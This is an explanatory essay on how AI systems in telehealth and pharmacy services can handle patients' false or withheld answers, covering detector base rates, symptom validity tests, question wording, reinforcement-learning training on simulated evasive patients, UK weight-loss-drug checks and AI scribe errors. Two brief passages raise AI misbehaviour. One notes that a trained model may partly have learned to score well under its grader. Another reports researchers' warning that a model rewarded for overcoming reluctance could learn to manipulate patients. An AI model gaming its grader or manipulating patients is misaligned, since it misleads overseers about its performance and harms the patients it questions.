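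The researchers measured dozens of signs in these texts, from word counts to emotional language, and none correlated clearly with lying. Detectors that did well on other collections fell to near chance on this one. Language models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, also performed near chance. They tended to call most texts truthful, but smaller models asked to reason step by step called too many texts lies.

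Velutharambath and colleagues also examined the reasons one small model, Mistral-7B, gave for its mistakes. It often classified lies as honest because the claims were factually plausible, and it classified honest texts as lies because it found them inaccurate or contradictory. In a clinic, the second mistake would mean treating a patient's honest error as a lie.

Stronger models released since then may do better, particularly when a lie conflicts with information they have. Persuasive essays about camels are also very different from medical histories. But users who want to deceive have better tools too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), lies reworded by a language model got past a text detector in 90.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 52.7 per cent for lies reworded by people.

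### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector will flag mostly honest people if few users lie. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 users lie. This base rate of 5 per cent is about the rate of malingering that *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites for ordinary clinical samples. Suppose also that the service's detector correctly classifies 70 per cent of liars and 70 per cent of honest users, which is close to the average in the research on text. It would then flag 35 liars and 285 honest users.

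The detector flags 35 of the 50 liars, but also 285 of the 950 honest users (30 per cent). Only 35 of its 320 flags (11 per cent) are correct.

If sensitivity and specificity were both 95 per cent, the detector would catch an average of 47.5 liars and wrongly accuse 47.5 honest users. Half its alarms would still be wrong. In general, with b for the base rate,

share of alarms that are right = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)).

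The same result is easier to see in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a user is lying are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An alarm from the better detector multiplies those odds by 95/5, or 19, which makes them even. The weaker detector's alarm multiplies them by only 70/30, or about 2.3.

The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates. The lowest is the illustrative figure for sildenafil customers who deny taking nitrates, and the highest is close to what American neuropsychologists estimated for injury and disability claims.

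| Base rate of lying (%) | Alarms that are right at 70% sensitivity and specificity (%) | Alarms that are right at 95% sensitivity and specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 89 |

A detector that is useful in a disability assessment could therefore be nearly useless at an online pharmacy. At a base rate of 5 per cent, a detector with 95 per cent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.4 per cent for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct.

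It is only mildly reassuring when the detector doesn't flag a user. At 70 per cent accuracy, it leaves 680 of the 1,000 users unflagged, and 15 of them are liars. That is about 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all users, but a pharmacy that relaxed its other checks for unflagged users would make lying easier for the people its detector had missed.

Published detectors also perform poorly when lies greatly outnumber truths, or the reverse. When 90 per cent of the statements were of one type, the average program in Loconte and colleagues' analysis classified 83.6 per cent correctly. A program that always gave the more common answer would have got 90 per cent right.

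### Questions that catch exaggeration

Psychologists who assess injury and disability claims have a better way to detect invented or exaggerated symptoms than studying how a person words a story. In a symptom validity test, they ask everyone the same questions, many of them about symptoms that sound plausible to a layperson but that genuine patients rarely report. They then count how many of these symptoms the person claims to have.

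The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) is a widely used example. Its 75 true-or-false items cover feigned depression, psychosis, neurological problems, memory loss and low intelligence. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* quotes the item "When I can't remember something, hints do not help". Someone faking memory loss may agree because it sounds suitably severe, without knowing that it is an unusual complaint.

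Researchers set the cut-off on a test for feigned symptoms by giving it to people whose honesty they already know. Some are feigners, either volunteers told to pretend or claimants exposed by other evidence, and the rest answer honestly. The researchers then choose a score that separates the two groups well. On the SIMS, a score above 16 suggests exaggeration. Lowering the cut-off would catch more feigners but also wrongly flag more honest patients.

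Sources disagree about how many honest people fail. Niesten and colleagues give a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent, based on experiments with people who feigned on request. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* gives a similar sensitivity, 91 per cent, but a false-alarm rate of about 35 per cent. The choice of comparison group may explain part of this gap, since people who are really ill have more symptoms to report than healthy volunteers.

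The disagreement over specificity matters much more for a failing score than for a passing one. If 30 per cent of claimants feign and the specificity is 90 per cent, 79 per cent of those who fail are feigning. If the specificity is 65 per cent, only 53 per cent are. Of those who pass, about 95 per cent are honest at the higher specificity and 94 per cent at the lower. The SIMS is therefore more reliable for ruling out feigning than for identifying it.

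Experts do not always become less suspicious when someone passes a test for feigning. Niesten and colleagues gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists the case of an asylum seeker with headaches and intrusive memories, who had a criminal record and might have to leave the country. The experts then learned that he had passed the SIMS, with a score of 14, and a memory test designed to detect poor effort. Their suspicion hardly changed. On average across the rounds of new information, 48 per cent of the forensic experts and 25 per cent of the others would still have mentioned possible feigning in their report. In a separate experiment, teaching students what a passing score means made little difference. Clinicians might also discount such scores if an AI system reported them.

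The memory test is a performance validity test, which sets a task so easy that even people with brain damage do fairly well. It measures effort, whereas a symptom validity test measures how credible the reported symptoms are. Neither shows the reason for a bad result, and *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* treats the motive for feigning as a separate question that the assessor has to investigate afterwards.

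Coaching is a threat to both. Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, report that lawyers in brain-injury cases routinely coach their clients for such tests. Coaching doesn't always work, since a person can know the symptoms of ADHD, for example, without knowing how many mistakes to make. In *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test*, healthy volunteers pretended to have ADHD while looking for shapes hidden in larger figures. Coached feigners performed no differently from uncoached ones, and all the feigning groups made more errors than real patients.

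A questionnaire may be easier to beat, because someone who knows which symptoms are implausible can deny having them. A chatbot could supply that knowledge in seconds, or fill in the answers itself. There seems to be no good published test of how much this helps people pass, so error rates measured before chatbots became common may be too low.

Symptom validity tests also detect only over-reporting. The SIMS counts the symptoms that a person claims, so it can't detect minimising or withholding. The man who wants sildenafil has no reason to claim that hints don't help his memory. He would pass, and his score would provide no evidence about whether he takes nitrates.

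### Contradiction, implausibility and intent

"Lie detection" can refer to three tasks, and language models are much better suited to some than others. A system can look for contradictions within an account, as when the vertigo patient first denies vomiting and later admits it. It can look for medical implausibility, where the account conflicts with what doctors know about illness. Or it can try to detect intent to deceive, where what people write conflicts with what they believe.

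Text can reveal contradictions and implausible claims. If a customer writes that he takes no medicines and later mentions a spray for chest pain, a capable model can point out the contradiction and explain why it matters. The model doesn't need to decide whether he lied, and often couldn't, because he may think a spray doesn't count as a medicine. Likewise, an implausible symptom may come from a rare disease, a misunderstanding or a badly chosen word.

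A language model can't read a user's intent to deceive directly from a message, because the message doesn't show what the user believes. Contradictions and implausible claims are only weak evidence of lying, since honest people also forget, misunderstand and correct themselves. A liar who prepares can also keep contradictions and implausible claims out of the story.

A model can't detect an omission from text alone if the remaining story is consistent and plausible. A man who takes nitrates and a man who takes no medicines can both write "No regular medicines", and the statement is medically plausible in either case. If the model accepts it from both men, it misses a dangerous omission, but if it suspects both, it wrongly accuses the man who told the truth.

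## Asking better questions and checking the answers

A model can't tell from the words "No regular medicines" whether a man is hiding that he takes nitrates. But it can ask him a better question, and the deployer can check his answer against another source. Good questions are easy to ask and work on people who forgot something, misunderstood or felt too embarrassed to volunteer it. If someone has decided to lie, though, the deployer usually needs to check.

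### Wording the question

If a form includes the question "Do you take any medicines?", users can easily lie and are likely to make mistakes. A better question for a man ordering sildenafil might be: "Many men who order this drug also have something for their heart. Which tablets, patches or sprays for chest pain have you used in the past month, even once?"

The opening sentence normalises the behaviour by presenting it as common, so that it is less embarrassing to admit. The question then asks which medicines he has used, not whether he has used any, so he has to contradict its premise to deny using any. It also mentions sprays, in case he thinks a spray doesn't count as a medicine.

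There is less evidence for normalising than its popularity suggests. O'Connor and Frias opened their survey with a normalising paragraph, but they had no comparison group that answered the survey without it.

Asking about amounts has somewhat better support. In *How to Ask Questions about Drinking and Sex* (1977), Blair, Sudman and colleagues tested different wordings in a large American survey. People reported larger amounts when asked long, open questions that used their own words for a behaviour than when asked short questions with fixed answers. This wording seems to do much less to get people to admit to a behaviour they would otherwise deny. It should therefore help more with a man who would report two drinks instead of six than with one who would claim not to drink.

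A clinician can also explain why she is asking, which could help patients who keep quiet because they think a fact doesn't matter. A general appeal to accuracy did not make people measurably more honest in Masters and colleagues' experiment, so an explanation probably works best when it is specific to the question. For example, a man who takes nitrates has a reason to say so if he is told, "Taking nitrates with this drug can make your blood pressure collapse."

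The best trial of question wording is *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007), which studied 224 patients of 20 American family doctors. Before the visit, patients listed what they wanted to discuss. Some doctors then asked "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" and others asked the same question with "anything" in place of "something". Asking with "something" cut unmentioned concerns by 78 per cent. Asking with "anything" had no clear effect, probably because it invites the answer "no". Neither version made visits longer. These patients wanted to raise their concerns, so the trial is good evidence about omissions but little evidence about what people want to keep secret.

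Asking again later gives a patient time to remember, or to decide that he trusts the questioner. Some users in the Oxford experiment added symptoms later in the conversation. If the second answer contradicts the first, the questioner still has to find out which is true.

All these techniques can also produce false admissions. Patients report more symptoms on a checklist than in their own words, and a question that presumes heavy drinking may lead a moderate drinker to overstate how much they drink. This risk is easier to accept when asking about nitrates, where a wrong "yes" leads to a conversation with a pharmacist, than when a wrong "yes" leads to a psychiatric diagnosis.

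### What models failed to ask

*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models question patients, separately from how well they diagnose. Its benchmark, MAQuE, has 3,000 simulated patients who speak vaguely, misremember and get upset, but do not set out to deceive. Each model could question a patient for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 then diagnosed the patient from each transcript, so differences in accuracy came from the questions.

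GPT-5 was right in 40.4 per cent of cases when it had only the patient's main complaint, and in 85.2 per cent when it had the whole file. GPT-4o's questions, the most useful of any model's, raised GPT-5's accuracy to 69.2 per cent, closing a little under two-thirds of the gap.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, obtained only 38.5 per cent of the relevant facts. This is partly because a patient revealed at most three facts per round and many cases contained more than 30. But models could have obtained a much higher share within that limit, and some stopped asking too soon. DeepSeek-V3 asked about five questions per patient, and its transcripts led to the right diagnosis 55.5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B, which is almost 80 times smaller, asked nearly ten and reached 65.0 per cent.

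Telling a model what to ask does not always help. Gong and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-Mini to cover the topics a doctor would, such as medical history and examination results, before ending the interview. Its accuracy fell from 51.4 to 48.6 per cent, and it obtained a smaller share of the facts. GPT-4o-Mini is a small model from 2024, and current ones may follow such a list much better, but the result gave developers a reason to try training instead of instructions.

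### Training on patients who hold back

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026), by a team at Google, describes a way to train this skill using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The team trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated patients, some of whom had instructions to withhold a decisive fact.

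One of these patients is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the doctor asks which one, not in response to general questions such as "anything else I should know?" The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks earlier and which can cause this swelling. A doctor who never asks for the name may diagnose an allergy and leave her on the drug.

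The model holds several conversations with the same patient. After each one, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the transcript and the treatment plan with the true facts of the case and gives a reward:

reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties.

Each item in the brackets runs from 0 to 1, and the penalties can total at most 3. Training then compares each conversation's reward with the average for that patient. Suppose four conversations with the woman score 2.4, 2.4, 1.2 and 1.2, and the model asked for the pill's name only in the first two. The average is 1.8, so training makes the questions in the first two conversations more likely and those in the others less likely.

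Thorough history-taking directly adds only a third of a point (3 × 1/9), but it also helps indirectly, because a missing fact lowers the scores for diagnosis and management. In a set of adversarial cases, where patients minimise emergencies or manipulate the doctor, the model loses 2 points for failing to ask a critical question and 3 for missing a warning sign. A length penalty also starts at 30 turns. Without it, the model worked through very long lists of symptoms.

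The researchers compared the trained model with the original on 200 new adversarial cases.

| Failure | Original model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5 | 31.5 |
| Recommended something unsafe for the patient | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The first two improvements are clear, while the third could be due to chance. Even after training, the model missed a critical question in more than four cases out of ten.

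The grader used the same scoring scheme in this test as in training, so the model may partly have learned to score well under that scheme. On two outside sets of cases, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Physicians who compared 97 pairs of conversations without knowing which model was which preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7 per cent of pairs. This is better evidence, although the patients were still simulated.

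In October, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) went further in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* and put people in the patient's role. They trained a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated psychiatric patients whose honesty could change during the conversation. At any turn, a patient might be truthful, withhold information, downplay, exaggerate or forget, depending partly on how the model had treated him. He might deny everything if the model asked about suicide too abruptly, but tell the truth if it first showed some understanding.

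The reward was again 3 times a clinical score minus penalties, but it gave more weight to rapport and risk assessment. Only the worst failure in each of two groups of safety failures counted, so that the model did not lose points twice for related mistakes.

For the human test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, running each scenario once with the trained model and once with the original. At each turn, they decided whether the model had done enough to be told a fact the patient was guarding. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. Its list of possible diagnoses was appropriate 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for the original.

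The trained model also took far longer, needing a median of 60 turns, while the original stopped after 8. The improvement in a scenario had no clear relation to the number of added turns, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the psychiatrists had agreed to stay until the end, and a distressed person at home might give up much sooner.

This study also provides a rare measure of how misleading results from simulated patients can be. With simulated patients and an automatic grader, the standardised benefit of training was about three times as large as with psychiatrists in both roles (2.11 against 0.71). The simulation correctly showed that training helped, but it was almost useless for predicting which scenarios would improve most. The same caution applies to the percentages from *ResidencyRL*'s adversarial cases.

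The remaining failures are the most relevant to falsified input. In 256 further simulations with difficult patients, the trained model failed to escalate urgent cases 12.9 per cent of the time, down from 30.5 per cent. Many of these patients hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. Schmidgall and colleagues note that a safety filter on the model's output can't help when the model fails to ask a question, because there is nothing to filter. They propose a checklist that stops the model from ending a conversation until it has covered the mandatory topics. They also warn that a model rewarded for overcoming reluctance might find manipulative ways to do it.

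### Where questions run out

Both training schemes rest on the assumption that the right question exists. Each patient's script contains the truth, and even the most deceptive patients in *ResidencyRL* are scripted to give in to persistent, empathetic probing. A real man who wants sildenafil has no instruction to give in. Luo and colleagues concluded that questioning recovers withheld facts but does nothing against invented ones.

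An answer is evidence only if honest and dishonest people tend to answer differently. If 99 per cent of men who take no nitrates say "no", and 99 per cent of men who take them and are determined to lie also say "no", the answer multiplies the odds of a lie by 99/99, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Asking ten times doesn't help unless the man slips up.

Checking an answer against a record made by someone else can be more accurate than trying to detect a lie. In the earlier illustration, 20 of 1,000 customers use nitrates and 8 of them deny it. Suppose pharmacy records list a recent nitrate prescription for 7 of those 8, and an outdated one for 10 of the 980 men who don't use nitrates. A search would then raise 17 alarms among the men who deny using nitrates, and 7 of those alarms (41 per cent) would be correct. For a lie detector with 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity, about 2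 per cent of alarms would be correct. A false alarm from the records also does less harm, because it leads to a specific question ("A pharmacy supplied a nitrate spray in March. Do you still have it?") rather than an accusation.

Every kind of independent verification has gaps, and every kind has a price.

| Check | What it can prove | Cost | Privacy burden | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
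| Medical records | A clinician recorded a diagnosis or prescription | Software links, consent and staff time | May expose a whole history to confirm one fact | People without a regular doctor, or with records abroad |
| Dispensing databases | A pharmacy supplied a drug on a certain date, but not that the patient took it | Low per search once connected | Reveals other medicines, including psychiatric ones | People whose medicines came from abroad, if a match is compulsory |
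| Measurements | The state of the body at that moment | A device, a visit or a laboratory | A reading or sample that may reveal more than intended | People who are housebound or far from a clinic |
| Live video | The person on camera has roughly the body described | An appointment and a member of staff | Shows the patient's body and home | People without a good connection or a private room |
| Third parties | What a doctor or relative knows | Other people's time, and delay | Tells someone else that the patient sought treatment | People without a doctor, or who can't safely involve family |

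A check has to test the specific claim that may be false. Having a patient step on bathroom scales during a video call can expose a false weight but not a false history of high blood pressure. A source can also be less independent than it looks. If a patient told his doctor last year that he takes no medicines, the note in his record is just an older self-report. A relative may also be repeating what the patient told her.

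A deployer can reduce the privacy burden by asking for less information. To sell a customer sildenafil safely, an online pharmacy needs to know whether anyone has recently supplied him with a nitrate or another drug that makes sildenafil dangerous. A database could return just that answer, without his full list of prescriptions.

### The British weight-loss drugs

Over several years, Britain's market for weight-loss injections has shown what happens when sellers rely on self-report. Injections such as Wegovy and Mounjaro have become very popular, and most users buy them privately, often online. They are licensed for people with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, and for overweight people with a related condition such as high blood pressure. Human prescribers decided who could have them, but many worked from an online form that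 gave them little more information than a language model would have.

*Staying safe with online pharmacies* reports that in January 2024, 20 online pharmacies sold BBC journalists prescription medicines, including weight-loss drugs, without adequate checks. The consumer organisation Which? also went undercover that year and found that giving a false weight was enough to proceed with online consultations at several pharmacies.

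On 31 January 2025, a coroner published a report on a death that involved a "tick box" online questionnaire, according to the law firm CMS. On 4 February, the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, issued new rules in its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025). They took effect immediately, according to Chemist+Druggist's *New online pharmacy regs ‘effective immediately’ amid weight loss risks*.

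Prescribers of weight-loss drugs may no longer base their decisions on a questionnaire alone. They must hold a two-way consultation and independently verify the patient's weight, height or body mass index. The General Pharmaceutical Council says "independently" means by some route other than the patient's own statement. Prescribers can use a video consultation, a visit, clinical records or contact with the patient's GP (family doctor), but not a telephone call. A photograph or recorded video isn't enough on its own, because weight is hard to judge from a picture and the patient may have edited it. If the prescriber can't verify the details, the pharmacy should direct the patient to someone who can assess them properly.

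The PDA, a pharmacists' association, welcomed the stricter treatment of weight-loss drugs but thought the guidance did not go far enough. Pulse's *Online weight-loss prescribers issued new rules that could increase GP workload* pointed to the extra work for GPs, who have to spend time helping when a seller verifies a customer's weight through them.

Eleven months later, the rules were still easy to get round. An ITV News reporter with a healthy weight used basic editing software to widen her waist, face and body in photographs, then applied to online pharmacies for weight-loss jabs. Within a week, three companies had approved her and sent out prescriptions, according to STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs* (updated 5 January 2026). Other companies prevented this by asking for a live video call or a photograph beside a set of scales. ITV did not name the three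 companies or publish replies from them. The regulator told ITV that a single photograph is not enough, and that it had already taken enforcement action against about 18 pharmacies. It later inspected all three companies. Two fell short of its standards and one remained under investigation, according to Pharmacy Business' *Doctored photos used to get skinny jabs online*.

In a BBC test in Northern Ireland, reported in early 2026, journalists ordered weight-loss drugs using an unedited photograph. It was four years old and lacked the hidden data that would have dated it. They also claimed a weight three stone (19 kilograms) above the true one. For someone 1.70 metres tall, that adds about 6.6 points to the body mass index, raising a healthy 24 to an obese 30.6. Two sellers, Voy and MedExpress, accepted the order, and the drugs arrived the next day, according to the BBC's *Online pharmacies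 rapped for selling weight-loss jabs without full checks*.

Voy replied that UK-registered clinicians prescribe its treatments only after a thorough assessment, and that it had updated its checks. MedExpress said it had been working with the regulator on stronger safeguards since April 2025 and would have them in place by April 2026. Another pharmacy, Oushk, told the BBC that it asks customers to step on scales during a live video call, so the stricter check is feasible.

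Which? ran another test in 2026, this time with an undercover customer who gave a true weight, in the overweight range, but falsely claimed to have high blood pressure and supplied a fake GP address. Superdrug, MedExpress, Voy and Zava all sent the drugs without checking either claim.

Superdrug said its clinician had made a clinical judgement from what the customer reported. Zava said that it put safety first, that it relied on patients to be honest, and that giving false information breached its terms. Voy said it prescribes as standard to anyone with a body mass index of 25 or more, even without a related condition. MedExpress did not respond, though it says on its website that it sometimes prescribes to overweight people.

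Voy's reply complicates the result because, if Voy would have prescribed anyway, the false blood pressure claim didn't affect its decision. The test then shows more about whom Voy considers eligible than about how it checks. Superdrug's and Zava's replies are weaker defences, since clinical judgement can't correct a false claim that nobody has checked, and terms of service don't protect a patient who has ignored them.

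Six other sellers stopped the order. Boots, Numan, Morrisons and Pharmacy2U refused a consultation without genuine GP details. Simple Online Pharmacy and MyJuniper missed the fake address but asked for proof of high blood pressure. Simple Online Pharmacy would have accepted a GP's letter, a labelled medicine packet or a screenshot of a prescription. A customer who can edit a photograph of his waist can probably edit a screenshot too, so this check deters casual liars more than determined ones. Insisting on GP details works better, but it turns away honest customers who have no GP.

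These were small tests with one or a few customers each, and can't establish how often real buyers lie. They do show that when sellers check one claim more closely, a buyer can still succeed by lying about another. Which? found that checks on weight had tightened considerably since 2024, but its false claim about blood pressure, which fewer sellers checked, succeeded. The General Pharmaceutical Council had anticipated this, and expects pharmacist prescribers to verify the medical history of people who qualify through another condition. However, according to Chemist+Druggist's *Online pharmacies named in weight loss jab investigation*, a review by the regulator found that standards were "not always consistently met".

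### When a check is owed

No service can verify everything, and a clinic that demanded proof of every symptom would drive patients away. American tax law has a short rule for when to stop trusting a client, in section 10.34(d) of Circular 230, the Treasury Department's regulations for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service.

An adviser may generally rely in good faith on what a client says without verifying it, but may not ignore the implications of what the client has said or what the adviser actually knows. The adviser must make reasonable inquiries if the information seems incorrect or incomplete, or if it conflicts with an important fact or another assumption.

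Suppose a client tells his tax adviser that his delivery business had $40,000 of income and $12,000 of driving costs. The adviser can accept both figures. But if he has also mentioned that he sold his only car in January, the driving costs conflict with a known fact and she has to ask about them. He may have hired a van, in which case the return is correct and the question has taken a minute.

The rule suits language models because they are better at noticing contradictions than at detecting lies. *Staying safe with online pharmacies* similarly advises prescribers to watch for inconsistencies in what patients report and, if doubt remains, to seek further verification or decline to prescribe.

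The tax rule would have caught part of the deception in the Which? test. A seller who looked up the GP address would have found that it didn't exist, and would then have had to inquire. But the blood pressure claim was plausible and contradicted nothing, and ITV's edited photographs matched the false weight on the form. Under the tax rule alone, the sellers could have accepted both.

The British regulator therefore set a stricter standard for these drugs, under which the prescriber has to verify the patient's details even when nothing looks wrong. The difference makes sense because the tax authorities can audit a return years later and collect what is owed with interest, but correcting a patient's details later cannot undo a dangerous drug reaction.

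A rough calculation can help a deployer choose between the two standards. Let b be the share of users who give a false answer on a given point, s the share of those answers that a check would catch, H the average harm from each one that gets through, and C the cost of checking one user. Checking everyone is worthwhile when

b × s × H > C.

In the nitrate illustration, 8 of 1,000 customers lie and a search of pharmacy records exposes 7 of them, so b × s is 0.007. If a search costs £5 per customer, including the inconvenience to honest ones, it is worth doing once the average harm exceeds about £714 (5/0.007). The danger here is a life-threatening fall in blood pressure, so the average harm is far above £714 even if only some of the men who lie would suffer one. For a mild skin cream with an average harm of £50, the search would not be worth its cost, and it would be enough to inquire when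 something looks wrong.

The formula leaves out who bears the burden of a check. A check that costs most customers £5 may prevent a man without a GP from getting treatment, so a service that checks everyone should also offer another route, such as an in-person appointment.

### What Utah's pilots verify

Utah's two prescribing pilots show how these standards might work when an AI system makes the decision. Bruce reports that Utah lets an AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Before renewing a drug, Doctronic's chatbot checks a pharmacy database that is independent of the patient, so someone can't obtain a new drug simply by claiming to have taken it for years. A previous prescription also means that a clinician once considered the drug suitable, though that decision may be out of date. The chatbot still depends on patients to report whether they take their tablets,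 have side effects or have developed a new illness. A man whose blood pressure tablets make him faint might deny it to avoid a visit to the doctor, and the pharmacy's records would look the same either way. The records could reveal a dangerous combination with a drug from another pharmacy, if Doctronic's system looks for one.

Nolla Health's system has less information to check patients' answers against, because it writes first prescriptions for acne and there may be no earlier decision by a clinician to confirm. Utah limits the possible harm instead. Bruce reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. It is reasonable to trust patients more here, since few people have much to gain by faking acne and most of these treatments are fairly safe. But doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy, so if the list includes one,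 a patient's answer about whether she is pregnant matters much more than her description of her skin.

Physicians also supervise Nolla's system. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. This should catch poor choices by the AI, but the physician relies on the same answers from the patient. If a patient consistently hides a pregnancy, the prescription will look correct to both the AI and the physician. Utah could learn how often patients hide such information by contacting a random sample of them and, with their consent, comparing their answers with their medical records.

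## Writing summaries that show who said what

A service that can't check an answer can at least record who gave it. Suppose the 58-year-old man tells a nurse on the telephone that he takes no medicines, and her AI scribe writes "Patient says he takes no medicines". A model summarizing the note for his file shortens this to "Medicines: none". A month later a doctor copies that line into a referral letter, and the prescriber who receives it sees a definite entry and treats it as a finding. The scribe, the model and the doctor added nothing false, but the model dropped the words "Patient says", which would have given the prescriber a reason to check.

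Copying also makes one statement look like several. In the earlier illustration, 20 of 1,000 customers use nitrates and 8 of those 20 deny it, so a man who denies it has a 0.8 per cent chance of using them (8 of the 988 who deny it). Suppose his one answer is copied into three notes, and a reader counts each note as separate evidence. She in effect multiplies the 20 users by 0.4 three times instead of once, which leaves 1.28 users against 980 non-users. That gives a 0.13 per cent chance, about a sixth of the correct figure.

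### How AI scribes change what people said

The most detailed evidence on errors of this kind comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. One model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each reported error. The panel failed to refute at least one error in 31.3 per cent of the notes.

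Several of the surviving errors changed who had said or done something, or how definite it was.

| What went wrong | Example | Surviving findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| History became an examination | A telephone call produced a note with physical findings | 42 | 10 |
| A plan became a completed act | The ECG still to be arranged appeared as done that day | 32 | 11 |
| A question became an event | The doctor asked about a colleague's past advice, and the note recorded the advice as given that day | 20 | 8 |
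| A symptom became a denial | The patient reported inflamed knees, and the note recorded that he denied swelling | 16 | 4 |
| A home reading became a measurement | A temperature taken at home appeared among the vital signs, as 13.7°C | 13 | 4 |

These counts include repeats, because several searches could find the same error. The 42 findings in the first row come from about 13 distinct errors.

The overall error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8 per cent, while a model told to judge like an informal reader found them in 96.5 per cent. But clinicians who checked two samples of the surviving errors upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12, so these errors are mostly real.

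In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. A scribe that mishandles corrections could also keep the wrong answer when a patient denies taking medicines and then remembers a spray. The splint error happened in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

Scribes can also record denials that the patient never made. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five consultations in English and Spanish with 20 deliberate interpreting errors and played the recordings to two scribes. In one scene the clinician asks about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asks only about the red blood. The patient answers "No", and both notes record that the patient had neither. Black stools can be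 a sign of bleeding in the stomach, so a later doctor might rule out such bleeding based on a question the patient never heard.

The two scribes carried 11 and 12 of the 20 scripted errors into their notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in the patient's own statements. Twenty errors are too few for precise rates, and the products may have changed since researchers tested them in August 2025. But the result suggests that a scribe usually records what is said about a patient, whether or not it is true.

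Attribution can fail in everyday use too. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own or, after a nurse came into the room, included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy. Kuhn points out that such errors are hard to spot because the note still reads naturally.

### From "possible" to definite

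Models also drop expressions of uncertainty when they summarise existing notes. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 marked expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia". They asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) to write a handover summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five expressions into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this.

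The figures are approximate, because a rule-based program found the expressions and reviewers judged it right in only 82 per cent of a sample. Larger models may do better. The method also probably misses the error that matters for the sildenafil patient. Du and colleagues put "denies" in the same class as "no" and "absent", so a model that shortens "denies taking nitrates" to "no nitrates" would count as preserving the meaning.

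Doctors' notes misreported consultations long before AI scribes existed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one, the doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. An AI tool that writes millions of notes can repeat such errors far more often.

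### What a speaker believes and what is true

A model that summarises what a patient says has to keep the patient's beliefs apart from the facts. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, argued that models need this ability if doctors and lawyers are to rely on them. The same group later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In one task the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. But newer models (GPT-4o and later) were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, because they tended to correct the user instead.

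The models did much better with third-person statements ("Mary believes that..."), where newer models lost only 1.6 per cent of their accuracy. Summaries are normally in the third person, so the larger figure is a poor guide to how often a summary will go wrong. The tests also used general claims that a model could check against its own knowledge, which it can't do with a claim about one man's use of nitrates.

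Models seem to fail on first-person beliefs because they check whether the claim is true instead of answering the question about what the user believes. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models the same kind of question with 18 different expressions of belief. Accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones for "I believe", 50 points higher for "I vaguely remember" and 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". When a model tried to check the claim in its written reasoning, it answered only 25.1 per cent of the questions about false beliefs correctly, compared with 75.8 per cent otherwise. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent for "believe", "think" and similar expressions.

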